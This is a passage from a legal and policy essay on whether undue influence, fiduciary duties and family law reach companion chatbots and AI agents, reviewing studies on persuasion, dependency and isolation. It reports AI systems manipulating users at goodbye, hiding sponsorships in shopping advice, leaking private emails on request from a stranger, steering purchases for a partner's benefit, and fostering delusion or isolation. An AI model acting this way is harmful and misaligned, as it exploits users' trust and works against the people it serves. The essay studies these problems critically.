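Donors can cancel gifts obtained in these ways, and their dependants sometimes can too. Organisations may not ask people to borrow money or sell their homes to donate. They also have a general duty not to suppress a donor's free will, leave a family unable to support itself or mislead people about who is asking. The duty not to mislead would have covered what the recruiters told Molko.

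A court does not need a psychologist's testimony to decide whether a fundraiser refused to leave or blocked a phone call. But a devoted member may give gladly and feel no distress until years later, as lawyers for former believers pointed out at the time. The general duty about free will is meant for such cases, but it is vaguer, and a breach does not by itself entitle the donor to cancel the gift. The rule about affection comes closest to covering a companion chatbot that warns a lovesick user it will disappear unless he pays. But it applies to donations, and chatbot companies normally sell subscriptions.

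### The Victorian inquiry

The most recent attempt to draw the line comes from Australia. A committee of the Parliament of Victoria made 98 findings and 39 recommendations in its report of 29 July 2026, according to the parliament's page for the *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026). The committee received 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire, and held eight days of hearings.

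The committee decided that legislation should use the term "coercive high-control group" instead of "cult", which has no agreed definition and draws attention to what a group believes. *In their words* (2026), the second volume of the report, explains that the harm comes from "what groups do, not what they believe". Strong beliefs and strict rules alone do not make a group coercive. In the foreword, the committee's chair identifies the problem as the "deliberate use of harmful and controlling practices".

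Most of the second volume catalogues such practices, drawing on the accounts of former members and people close to them. Recruiters target lonely people, shower them with affection and reveal the group's demands gradually. Some find recruits through social media or online courses. Groups then restrict members' friendships, make belonging conditional on obedience and monitor members, sometimes digitally. The catalogue also includes "mind control/thought reform", listing the disputed theory as one type of conduct among others. The accounts show what can happen in these groups but not how often. The committee says that nobody can know the full extent of the problem, and that it heard too little from some communities.

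One witness said that everyone had seen part of the pattern "but no-one had the language for it" (Parliament of Victoria, 2025, transcript). The committee recommended a law reform review of the options for criminalising group-based coercion (Inside State Government, *Victorian Parliamentary committee calls for action on coercive high-control groups*) and did not try to write a new offence itself. The review is due to report by July 2028 (Hassan, 2026, *Inside Australia's Landmark Cult Inquiry Report*). The Daily Aus' *Victorian inquiry report leaks details of cult survivors* describes criminalisation itself as a main recommendation and gives 2029 as the target for new laws. The government has until late January 2027 to respond.

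A rule about conduct is harder to write for a chatbot than for a sect, because a chatbot acts on users only through words. In the United States, regulating those words also raises free-speech questions. Some conduct can still be separated from the views a chatbot expresses. A regulator can ask whether the chatbot concealed who runs it, told a user to hide their conversations from her family, or threatened to end the relationship unless she paid. The answers do not depend on what, if anything, the chatbot was promoting.

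Concealment is the hardest of these to carry over from *Molko*. Most users know that they are talking to a machine and which company sells it, unlike a recruit who thinks he is visiting a farm. They are less likely to know what the developer trained it to do. If a company advertises a chatbot as a neutral confidant but trains it to keep people talking, a user could say that she did not know what she was agreeing to. If the company plainly discloses this training and she keeps using the chatbot, her position is closer to Robin George's, and a standard that depends on deception would not protect her.

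## Whether trust in a chatbot is a relationship the law protects

A user who knows she is talking to a chatbot may still come to rely on it. Undue influence, unlike the fraud claim in *Molko*, does not require a lie, but it usually requires a relationship of influence. In *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, Paterson and Bant (2026) ask whether the doctrine can deal with AI services that shape their users' choices. They note that courts have generally applied it to influence between humans, whereas an AI system is not sentient and serves purposes that humans have defined. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI does not apply in the United Kingdom, and *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques* (2026) asks whether a contract there is valid if an AI system manipulated someone into signing it.

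### Influence that passes through software

In most undue influence cases, the person who wins the other's trust also uses it and keeps the money. With a chatbot, the user trusts the software, but the company gets the money. Courts have dealt with a similar split in cases where a husband had influence over his wife and a bank held the mortgage. But the rule in those cases depends on the husband having wronged his wife. A chatbot is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so the company would have no wrong to be put on inquiry about.

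A simpler approach is to treat the chatbot as the company's means of influencing the user. Suppose a charity's staff wrote to a lonely donor for years under the name of an invented friend, and he gave the charity his savings. He trusted the friend rather than the charity, but a court would hardly let the charity keep the money just because the friend did not exist. A company that runs a companion chatbot likewise chooses the character, stores what the user confides and can change how the chatbot behaves. The comparison is imperfect because nobody at the company writes the messages or has this user in mind. But that difference matters mainly to fault, and *Hammond* shows that a court can undo a gift even if the recipient meant no harm.

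The user would have to prove the relationship from the facts, since courts do not presume that a chatbot has influence over its user. The closest precedent may be the case of a secretary-companion who had influence over her elderly employer. A court would want to know whether the user consulted the chatbot before making decisions about money, usually did what it suggested, and had stopped asking other people, such as a relative or an accountant. Frequent use does not create such a relationship if the user asks only for things like recipes and football scores.

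She would also need a transaction that calls for an explanation. A subscription at the advertised price does not call for one, so the presumption would mainly help users who had spent or given away far more than companionship normally costs.

### Duties that a chatbot's own words create

Undoing a transaction does not help a user whose adviser was disloyal in other ways. A fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship, so a lawyer who takes a secret commission breaches it even if the client got a fair price. Courts impose the duty automatically in some professions and can also find it in other relationships based on the facts.

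In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (April 2026), Marks argues that courts can already hold that a company deploying a chatbot owes a user a fiduciary duty. They would look at how the company designs and markets the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users actually rely on it. Marks considers the conversation the new element, because what the system says, and the trust this builds, can create the duty. A company might sell a general-purpose assistant and promise nothing about money. If the assistant then spends months telling a user that it understands her finances better than her bank does, and that she should always check with it first, those messages could create a duty that nobody at the company decided to accept. The company would owe the duty because it put the system in front of a vulnerable person.

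Marks would impose three duties:

- **Loyalty** would bar the deployer from using its position for its own benefit, taking kickbacks or exploiting a user's emotional reliance.
- **Care** would require competence suited to what the system was built to do and can actually do.
- **Confidentiality** would stop the deployer from disclosing or making money from what the user confided, unless it had permission.

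The extent of these duties depends on the system's role. Marks's spectrum runs from systems that companies market for roles such as therapist or adviser to systems that users credit with an authority the system never claimed. Even a company that deployed a "doctor bot" would not owe all of a doctor's duties. But a company could not use its standard terms to disclaim the duties it did owe, since it would then profit from users' trust while refusing the responsibility that comes with it.

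Many of the hard cases will fall near the weaker end, because people who want emotional support mostly use general-purpose chatbots. A company that never offered advice on inheritance could fairly object to a duty that exists only because one user trusted its chatbot without question. Undue influence might be easier to prove in these cases than a fiduciary duty. Mrs Osborn never claimed to be Mr Pritler's financial adviser, but she still had to return his investments. A user could therefore have a relationship of influence with a deployer that owes her no fiduciary duty, although she could rely on that relationship only to undo a transaction.

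### Why the information fiduciary proposal failed

Lawyers have tried before to bring technology companies under fiduciary law. TeachPrivacy's *AI Companies Should Have Information Fiduciary Duties* traces the idea to the Canadian scholar Ian Kerr, who wrote in 2001 that some relationships between online services and their users had every element of a fiduciary relationship. Jack Balkin popularized the idea in the 2010s under the name "information fiduciaries", arguing that companies holding vast amounts of personal data should owe their users duties like those of a financial adviser who handles a client's assets. Legislators discussed the proposal, but it never became established in law.

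Marks thinks fiduciary law was a sound starting point but that social networks and search engines were the wrong companies to apply it to. Fiduciary relationships have a defined purpose, such as managing a pension. The weaker party hands over a task or a decision, and becomes vulnerable by trusting the other to carry it out. Someone scrolling through a social network may be vulnerable because the company knows so much about her, but she has not entrusted it with a task or a decision. By contrast, companies market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, and users ask them what to do.

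Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, give a similar account of the failure and add that platforms serve many users whose interests conflict. A marketplace, for example, cannot be loyal to every seller who wants the top place in its search results. A chatbot avoids some of this conflict because it talks to one person at a time, but one still arises if an advertiser is paying to reach that person.

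Another objection is that a company cannot serve its users loyally when it also owes duties to its shareholders. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief by Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), points out that in health care and finance, duties to patients and clients already exist alongside corporate duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. This answers the claim that the duties are incompatible, but a company whose main product is attachment might still have to change what it sells in order to comply.

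Marks also discusses a newer proposal by Balkin and Ian Ayres, who regard AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They would judge an AI system's conduct by objective standards, including fiduciary standards where it does a fiduciary's work, because it has no state of mind for a court to examine. Marks accepts this but says it leaves out the prior question of when a system is doing that work. The four kinds of evidence are meant to answer that question.

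### The argument from family law

Some users of companion chatbots want company more than advice. In *AI Companions and Family Law*, Huntington, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the law should take their attachment as seriously as it takes attachment between people. Huntington accepts that the relationship is not reciprocal and that the chatbot's love is an illusion. But people experience it as a relationship, and Huntington starts from that experience because attachment leaves people open to abuse and exploitation even when it is one-sided.

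In Huntington's view, the reasons behind family law also apply to relationships with AI. States support stable relationships because children and adults do better in them, and they intervene in abusive ones because these harm the people involved and society. Family law also offers practical lessons. The law must often intervene to correct an imbalance of power, and therapists need a licence, while chatbots sold as therapy have faced no similar check.

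In an interview for Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, Huntington said that users feel attached to the chatbot, but that the other party to the relationship is the company behind it. Huntington is not asking courts to treat a chatbot as a spouse. The article suggests that regulators ask whether users can detach, whether they know that the empathy is synthetic, and whether the product guards against over-reliance and coercive intimacy.

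A user's attachment to a chatbot is a better argument for a new statute than for a claim under existing law. The English coercive control offence requires two people to be "personally connected", and strong feelings for a product do not meet that requirement. Comparing the attachment to a marriage would not help the user much in an undue influence case either, because the company could argue that affection explained her spending, as it explains large gifts between spouses. She would do better to show that she relied on the chatbot's judgment, as a client relies on an adviser.

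That argument from affection is weaker, though, when the money goes to a company. A wife's gift stays within a marriage for which her husband has probably made sacrifices too, and a court can look at what each gave, whereas the company risks nothing for the user. A court that followed Huntington in asking who is really on the other side would have less reason to treat a large payment as an ordinary act of love.

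*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) also locates the problem in the company's power. It warns that companies that control intimacy on a large scale gain opportunities to use it to control people. It also rejects the stereotype that users are socially inadequate. Loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense attachment, which often grows gradually out of practical use, and users typically know that the chatbot is not a person even while they find the conversations meaningful. Most of them therefore learn nothing new from a reminder that "this is an AI", and it does not end the relationship.

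Fraser and colleagues propose an open-ended duty of care, which fits a companion chatbot more easily than a full duty of loyalty would. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A duty of loyalty would also restrict what the company may gain, even when the user comes to no harm. A court could enforce a duty of care without deciding whether a chatbot may ever encourage someone to renew a subscription, but the duty might not cover a company that profits from users' trust without harming them.

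### Loyalty when an AI agent acts for the user

Loyalty is easier to judge when software carries out tasks as well as conversing. AI agents are systems that do this with little supervision, such as by booking a flight or buying groceries. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, but chooses the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user got what she asked for, within her budget, and may never learn that she overpaid. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

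Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that Congress should impose a duty of loyalty on the developers and deployers of such agents. They place it on companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The duty would have four parts:

1. **Disclosure.** The company must reveal referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial ties that could affect the agent's decisions.
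2. **No harmful steering.** The agent must not direct users to the company's own products or partners in ways that materially damage the users' interests.
3. **Limited use of data.** The company may use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
4. **Consent to serious actions.** In sensitive areas such as finance, the agent must obtain the user's approval before certain high-stakes steps.

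They consider disclosure alone too weak because the user cannot see the options that the agent passed over. Their example is Amazon's shopping assistant, which recommends purchases using a shopper's history and preferences. Shoppers do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against others or whether advertising relationships affect the result.

Marks and the brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues disagree less than they seem to about whether courts could impose a duty of loyalty without new legislation, because they rely on different areas of law. Marks writes that "courts can do this work now", while Genasci Smith and colleagues think that the common law, the body of rules that judges have developed, is unlikely to do so. They reason that agency law, which governs people who act for others, requires the user to have direct control over the agent's actions. Marks relies on the courts' wider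 practice of finding fiduciary relationships from the facts, where trust and vulnerability can be enough. Both could be right if courts refused to call the company the user's agent but held that it had invited and betrayed the user's trust. No ruling has yet tested this.

Companion chatbots mostly fall outside the Stanford proposal, which covers a company only when its agent acts with authority a user has delegated, and only within that authority. A chatbot that says "I'd miss you if you cancelled" is not carrying out a task for anyone. The limit makes the proposal easier to enact and enforce, but it leaves out people who rely on a chatbot's opinion and then act for themselves, some of whom Marks's approach would cover.

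According to the brief, private lawsuits would not be enough even for agents, because users rarely notice the disloyalty and each loses little. The user in the $450 purchase loses $25. Undue influence has the same limitation, since a $25 loss is too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes "fiduciary design", which would make loyalty a principle of design as well as law. This would prevent betrayals that a user would never discover. A designer would still need to know what is in the user's interest, which is clear enough when someone wants a low price on a kettle but much less clear when someone enjoys talking to a chatbot for five hours a night.

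### Whether AI systems can be loyal at all

Cheong and colleagues doubt that current AI agents can meet fiduciary duties, and give three main reasons.

Agency law assumes that one person acts for another, but an AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that built the product and the user who gives the instructions. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) sees a similar problem in the hidden parties behind an agent. Lee thinks agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with them, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

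Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents fail to fulfill the duties themselves. They cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 language models that gave shopping recommendations. Most of the models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and the models hid the sponsorship from users through omission and slanted presentation, without explicit lies. In another study they describe, someone other than the owner presented a request as urgent, and agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information, such as bank details and medical records.

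Their last reason is that the threat of liability cannot deter software, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. A human broker, by contrast, may stay honest for fear of losing a licence.

These are good reasons not to call an AI agent a fiduciary, but Marks and the Stanford paper would place the duty on a company, which has money and a reputation. If the company cannot make its product loyal, it can stop inviting people to rely on it for important decisions. The sponsored recommendations look more like a commercial choice than a technical limit, since the models promoted some predatory services when operators instructed them to. The emails are different, because a company may have tried hard to prevent such a leak and failed. A court would have to judge that failure by what a careful company could have done, but there is no settled professional standard for AI agents.

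Liability is still hard to assign when several companies are involved. A deployer may have added only a name and a character to a model whose tendencies come from the developer's training, and it may be unable to see or change those tendencies. Marks's answer is that the deployer put the system in front of the user. This gives the user someone to sue, but it could leave a small firm liable for a developer's decision.

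A claim of undue influence mostly does not depend on whether an AI can be loyal. A user has to show only that she trusted or depended on the chatbot enough to give it influence, not that it was capable of serving her interests. People often trust someone who is unfit to be trusted, and that is when they most need a remedy.

### What *Heppner* decided

Companies that want to deny any relationship of trust can point to *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the confidentiality ruling discussed earlier in connection with wills. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant in New York, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to work through his defence, producing 31 documents. He argued that they were protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of evidence. According to Mixon's *The illusion of the confidant* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff held that they were not.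 Privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes the client fiduciary duties and can be disciplined for misconduct. Claude's terms of service also allowed Anthropic to train on what Heppner typed and to disclose it to government authorities.

A chatbot company could quote the words "trusting human relationship" in its defence, but they concern privilege, not undue influence. Privilege depends on whether the law already recognises a relationship as confidential. Because it keeps relevant evidence from a court, judges have reason to confine it to a few recognised professions. In an undue influence case, the court asks how much one party actually relied on the other. The stronger party need not hold a licence or have promised to keep secrets. Courts have applied the doctrine to a neighbour who did the shopping and to the owner of a company whose junior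 employee pledged her flat.

The parties also differ, because Heppner was trying to keep evidence from prosecutors, not to recover something he had given Anthropic under Claude's influence. Rakoff therefore had no reason to consider whether Heppner had come to depend on Claude or whether Anthropic had gained from that dependence.

The statement that Claude owes no fiduciary duties leaves open whether its deployer owes them. Marks agrees that the software owes none but argues that the deployer sometimes does. Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, describes the chat window as a product engineered to make people feel heard in confidence, and argues that the burden should therefore fall on its designers. On this view, the gap between the trust people feel and the protection they get is a reason for the law to act.

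In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan federal court held that using ChatGPT to prepare a lawsuit did not forfeit the separate protection for material prepared for litigation, because chatbots are "tools, not persons". Mixon contrasts this with Rakoff's ruling, which treated Claude as a third party with its own terms and data practices.

That contrast could matter a good deal in an undue influence case. If a chatbot is the user's own tool, like a word processor, the company can say that she influenced herself, but if the company is a third party to the conversation, someone else could have influenced her. Rakoff's approach therefore helps a claimant on this point, even though Heppner lost. The label "tool" also fits a chatbot that a litigant uses to organise his own thoughts better than it fits a companion that the company has instructed to be affectionate and to remember birthdays.

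### Persuasion without a relationship

Some of the strongest evidence that chatbots can change minds involves no relationship. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them. The experiments covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

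On a 100-point scale of agreement, the typical version of the chatbot moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. The most persuasive models filled their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may persuade better.

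These figures come from experiments with paid participants, so they do not show how much chatbots change opinion in ordinary life. Tappin explains in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the measured effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done otherwise. Someone who would have read a persuasive newspaper article instead might have changed her mind anyway. In the experiments, a conversation persuaded people roughly 40% to 50% more than a short written message did, so the chatbot's added effect over the message was smaller than its total effect.

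The participants did not depend on the chatbot or defer to it, and they could stop after a couple of exchanges, so a court would find no relationship of influence. California's overpersuasion test can apply without an existing relationship, but it requires unusual susceptibility and excessive pressure, and a short conversation at home about tax policy involves neither. False claims may amount to deception, but a voter who believes one has usually lost nothing she could sue over, and a court cannot rescind a change of opinion.

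A companion chatbot that talks politics with the same person for a year is a harder case. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* describes one that gradually reflects and reinforces a user's ideological stance until the user's views become more intolerant, and finds significant gaps in how UK law covers this and three other situations. This user may well trust the chatbot enough to establish a relationship of influence. Undue influence would still give her no remedy unless she had made a gift or a contract, such as a donation to a party the chatbot favoured. A duty of loyalty might help if a political group had paid the deployer to steer her. It would be much harder to apply if the chatbot had only agreed, slightly more warmly each time, with views she already partly held.

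## What studies show about dependency and isolation

A relationship of influence is more dangerous when the user also depends on the chatbot and has nobody else to ask. Since 2025 researchers have measured dependency and isolation in chatbot users, mostly with questionnaires and stored conversations. A court has to decide what happened to one particular person, but these studies usually report averages across hundreds of people.

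### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, who agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics (such as what they were grateful for), impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness (scored 1 to 4), socialising with family and friends (0 to 5) and emotional dependence (1 to 5). The dependence questions asked whether people felt distress at being separated from the chatbot and felt that they needed it.

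Participants were assigned a version of the chatbot and a kind of topic, but chose how long to talk. The trial is therefore much better evidence about voice and topic than about heavy use. The figures below are regression coefficients adjusted for each person's starting score, and a plus sign means more loneliness or dependence.

| Comparison | Random assignment? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
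|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Expressive voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time with the chatbot each day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

Even the randomised comparisons by Fang and colleagues don't capture the full effect of voice, because the researchers adjusted for time spent and people given a voice version talked for longer. The advantages of voice also faded among people who talked the most.

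Heavier users also socialised less (coefficient −0.05). Long conversations may have kept them from other people, or people who were lonely that month may have talked longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps, but it cannot account for later events, such as a participant's partner leaving in the second week.

Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so something else, such as the season, could have caused these changes. Participants used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day, and after the first week their dependence averaged 1.45, close to the bottom of the scale. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every night.

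### Trials that changed the chatbot or took it away

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied a chatbot's personality. The researchers altered a language model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

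People who used the relationship-seeking versions reported 6.0 points more sadness on a 100-point scale when conversations ended than people who used the relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. But they found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed, and the gap in engagement between the two groups shrank from 11 points to 4. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial with a single conversation for comparison and found that four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

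This is good evidence that a design choice can increase dependency, although feeling sad when a chat ends is much less serious than being unable to stop. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, so a company does not need an extreme design to increase it. The subject of conversation affected reliance even more. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher than those assigned to politics, and outside an experiment the user is often the one who raises an emotional subject.

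Chatbot sycophancy seems to affect how people feel about their friends more than how often they see them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those given a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with a neutral one. They spent no less time with others, but the gap between their willingness to ask friends and family for advice and their willingness to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale.

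In a separate experiment with 592 people, Ibrahim and colleagues asked what participants expected from a later conversation with someone close to them. Those who had just used the sycophantic chatbot thought it would take more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. People who feel this way may stop asking friends and family for independent advice, even if they still see them regularly.

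The best evidence on whether chatbots replace human contact comes from an experiment in which people stopped using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, a small difference compared with the normal variation between people. In-person interaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

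About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their chats concerned relationships or personal reflection. When they lost access, some asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have typed. In written answers, 7.7% of the two-week group mentioned doing this, and 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

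The participants knew whether they had given up AI, and they reported their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. Zhao and colleagues gave the comparison group a day without AI partly to reduce this problem. They also found that people who had used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, though those who had held an account longer did. The result for daily hours makes it harder to treat the correlations in the MIT and OpenAI trial as proof that long daily sessions cause loneliness.

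### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

A chatbot can also make it harder to leave a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six widely used companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The AI model GPT-4o wrote the user's messages in 200 conversations with each app and sent a farewell after four exchanges. Two researchers then classified the app's reply.

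| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the five apps that used such tactics. The average is 31% when Flourish is included. The paper's abstract gives 43%, which does not match these counts. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Apps also claimed to need the user, hinted that they had more to tell, and role-played physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

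De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion they had built, and randomly varied how it replied when people said goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 more messages when it replied with an ordinary goodbye, and 3.60 when it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing". This was the largest effect and the basis for the claim that engagement rose by up to 14 times, though the published averages imply nearly 16. Time spent rose about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

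People stayed out of curiosity or to object, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving. In the experiment, the messages therefore delayed people against their stated wishes, but a delay of a minute or two is not dependency. The tactics are also less common in ordinary use than the table suggests, because users usually leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell.

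Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay. It also sold no premium extras at the time, but six apps are too few to tell whether its business model made the difference. Tactics such as asking "You're leaving already?" pressure a user to stay in the chat. They don't amount to isolation in the legal sense, because a controlling partner usually objects to where the victim is going and whom she will see there.

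### Dependency in real conversations

Anthropic has published the largest set of base rates. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that did not reflect their values.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. The researchers think this figure is probably an underestimate because people seldom return to a chat to report what happened next. The risk was higher in some areas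 of life, such as relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% of conversations had at least moderate potential for one of the harms.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe signs of reliance. If those were all the cases in the sample, the rate was about one in 400. In the severe cases, users consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first. Roughly a quarter of the 3,850 conversations involved users whose other support had collapsed because they had nobody, were estranged from their families or had rejected help. Most of the rest involved users who had some support, but with gaps.

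These are rates per conversation, not per person. A dependent user may have 20 conversations a day and show signs of dependency in only one. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user lost their social support before or after they began to rely on Claude. The rates for Claude may not apply to companion apps, which attract different users and behave differently.

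Long records of individual users exist, but they come from people who were harmed. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained the chat histories of 19 such users, containing 391,562 messages. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. An AI model labelled 15.5% of the users' own messages as showing delusional thinking.

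Two of the labels are relevant to isolation. One marks messages in which the chatbot claims a special connection with the user compared with other people, such as a promise to keep speaking the truth to the user "even if no one else listens". Seventeen of the 19 users received at least five such messages. On average, these made up 7.7% of the chatbot's messages to a user. The other label marks messages in which users said they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off. Sixteen users sent at least five of these.

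The labels are only approximate. When people checked a sample, they agreed with the AI model's label on 7 of the 11 messages it had marked as claiming a special connection. Such a claim is also milder than telling someone to avoid his family. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, but this could be because romance kept people talking or because it came up when they were already absorbed. The logs have no comparison group, so they cannot show how common any of this is among ordinary users.

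*DelusionEval* (2026) reports that current chatbots still show behaviours linked to users' delusions. The test, built from the transcripts of 18 users who reported delusional spirals, gives chatbots 677 conversation histories and measures how they reply.

### Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

Companion chatbots also help some people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, students with a wellness companion reported better emotional and general well-being than students without one.

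The same review describes a study in which texting daily with a randomly assigned fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting daily with an AI companion. But the human pairs had met briefly beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

These findings are compatible with the results from people who gave up ChatGPT, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening even if weeks of use leave them fewer occasions to talk to people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026), summarising earlier studies, describes companions as highly useful for isolated people but warns that heavy, dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, particularly for users who lack strong support. The people who could benefit most from companions may therefore also be the ones most harmed by heavy use.

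A company could not defeat an undue influence claim just by showing that its chatbot benefited the user. Mrs Osborn fed Mr Pritler and did his shopping, and the court still set aside his gift to her. But the evidence of benefit is a good reason not to treat every lonely person's attachment to a chatbot as a sign of abuse.

### Three routes to isolation

Under coercive control law, most explicitly in Scotland, isolation counts when the abuser caused it. A chatbot user may have become isolated in at least three ways, only one of which closely resembles what an abusive partner does.

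**Selection** means people turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Selection can make chatbots look harmful in a survey even if they have no effect.

**Substitution** means that a chatbot takes over time or tasks that used to involve other people, without criticising those people. Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence because they assigned participants at random, so selection cannot explain the difference between their groups. The evidence for companion apps is weaker. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person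 (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and less time with people was associated with lower well-being. But the second survey measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, so users who already saw people less may have had more time for Character.AI.

**Active discouragement** means that the chatbot's own messages push the user away from others, by criticizing his friends, treating time with them as a betrayal or telling him to keep secrets from them. The evidence for this comes mainly from individual cases, including messages alleged in lawsuits. None of the trials above tested it, and it would be hard to justify an experiment that tried to turn people against their families. The closest available measure of how often it happens is the number of claims of special connection in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied. By contrast, some of the heavily reliant users in Anthropic's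 data avoided human help even though Claude had recommended it.

The three can overlap. A widower may download a companion app because he is lonely, let it replace his weekly call to a friend, and then hear from it that the friend never really cared.

### Proving the cause in a single case

A court cannot determine from average results why the man who talked to a chatbot every evening for eight months stopped phoning his brother. It would need evidence about him in particular. The results do show that people can substitute a chatbot for human contact, which might help an expert witness explain how this happens, but the effects are small and many participants noticed no change.

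His phone records would be the best evidence of selection. If his calls had dwindled before he opened his account, the chatbot did not cause that decline. His first conversations might also help, especially if he wrote in the first week that he had nobody to talk to. Neighbours and relatives could describe his life in the year before.

To prove substitution, he would want to show that the calls were regular until he signed up and became rarer as he used the chatbot more. It would help if he now chatted at the hour when he used to phone, or asked the chatbot about problems he once took to his brother. The strongest evidence would be that he started phoning again during an outage or a month without a subscription. The company would look for another explanation, such as a quarrel, a new job or depression.

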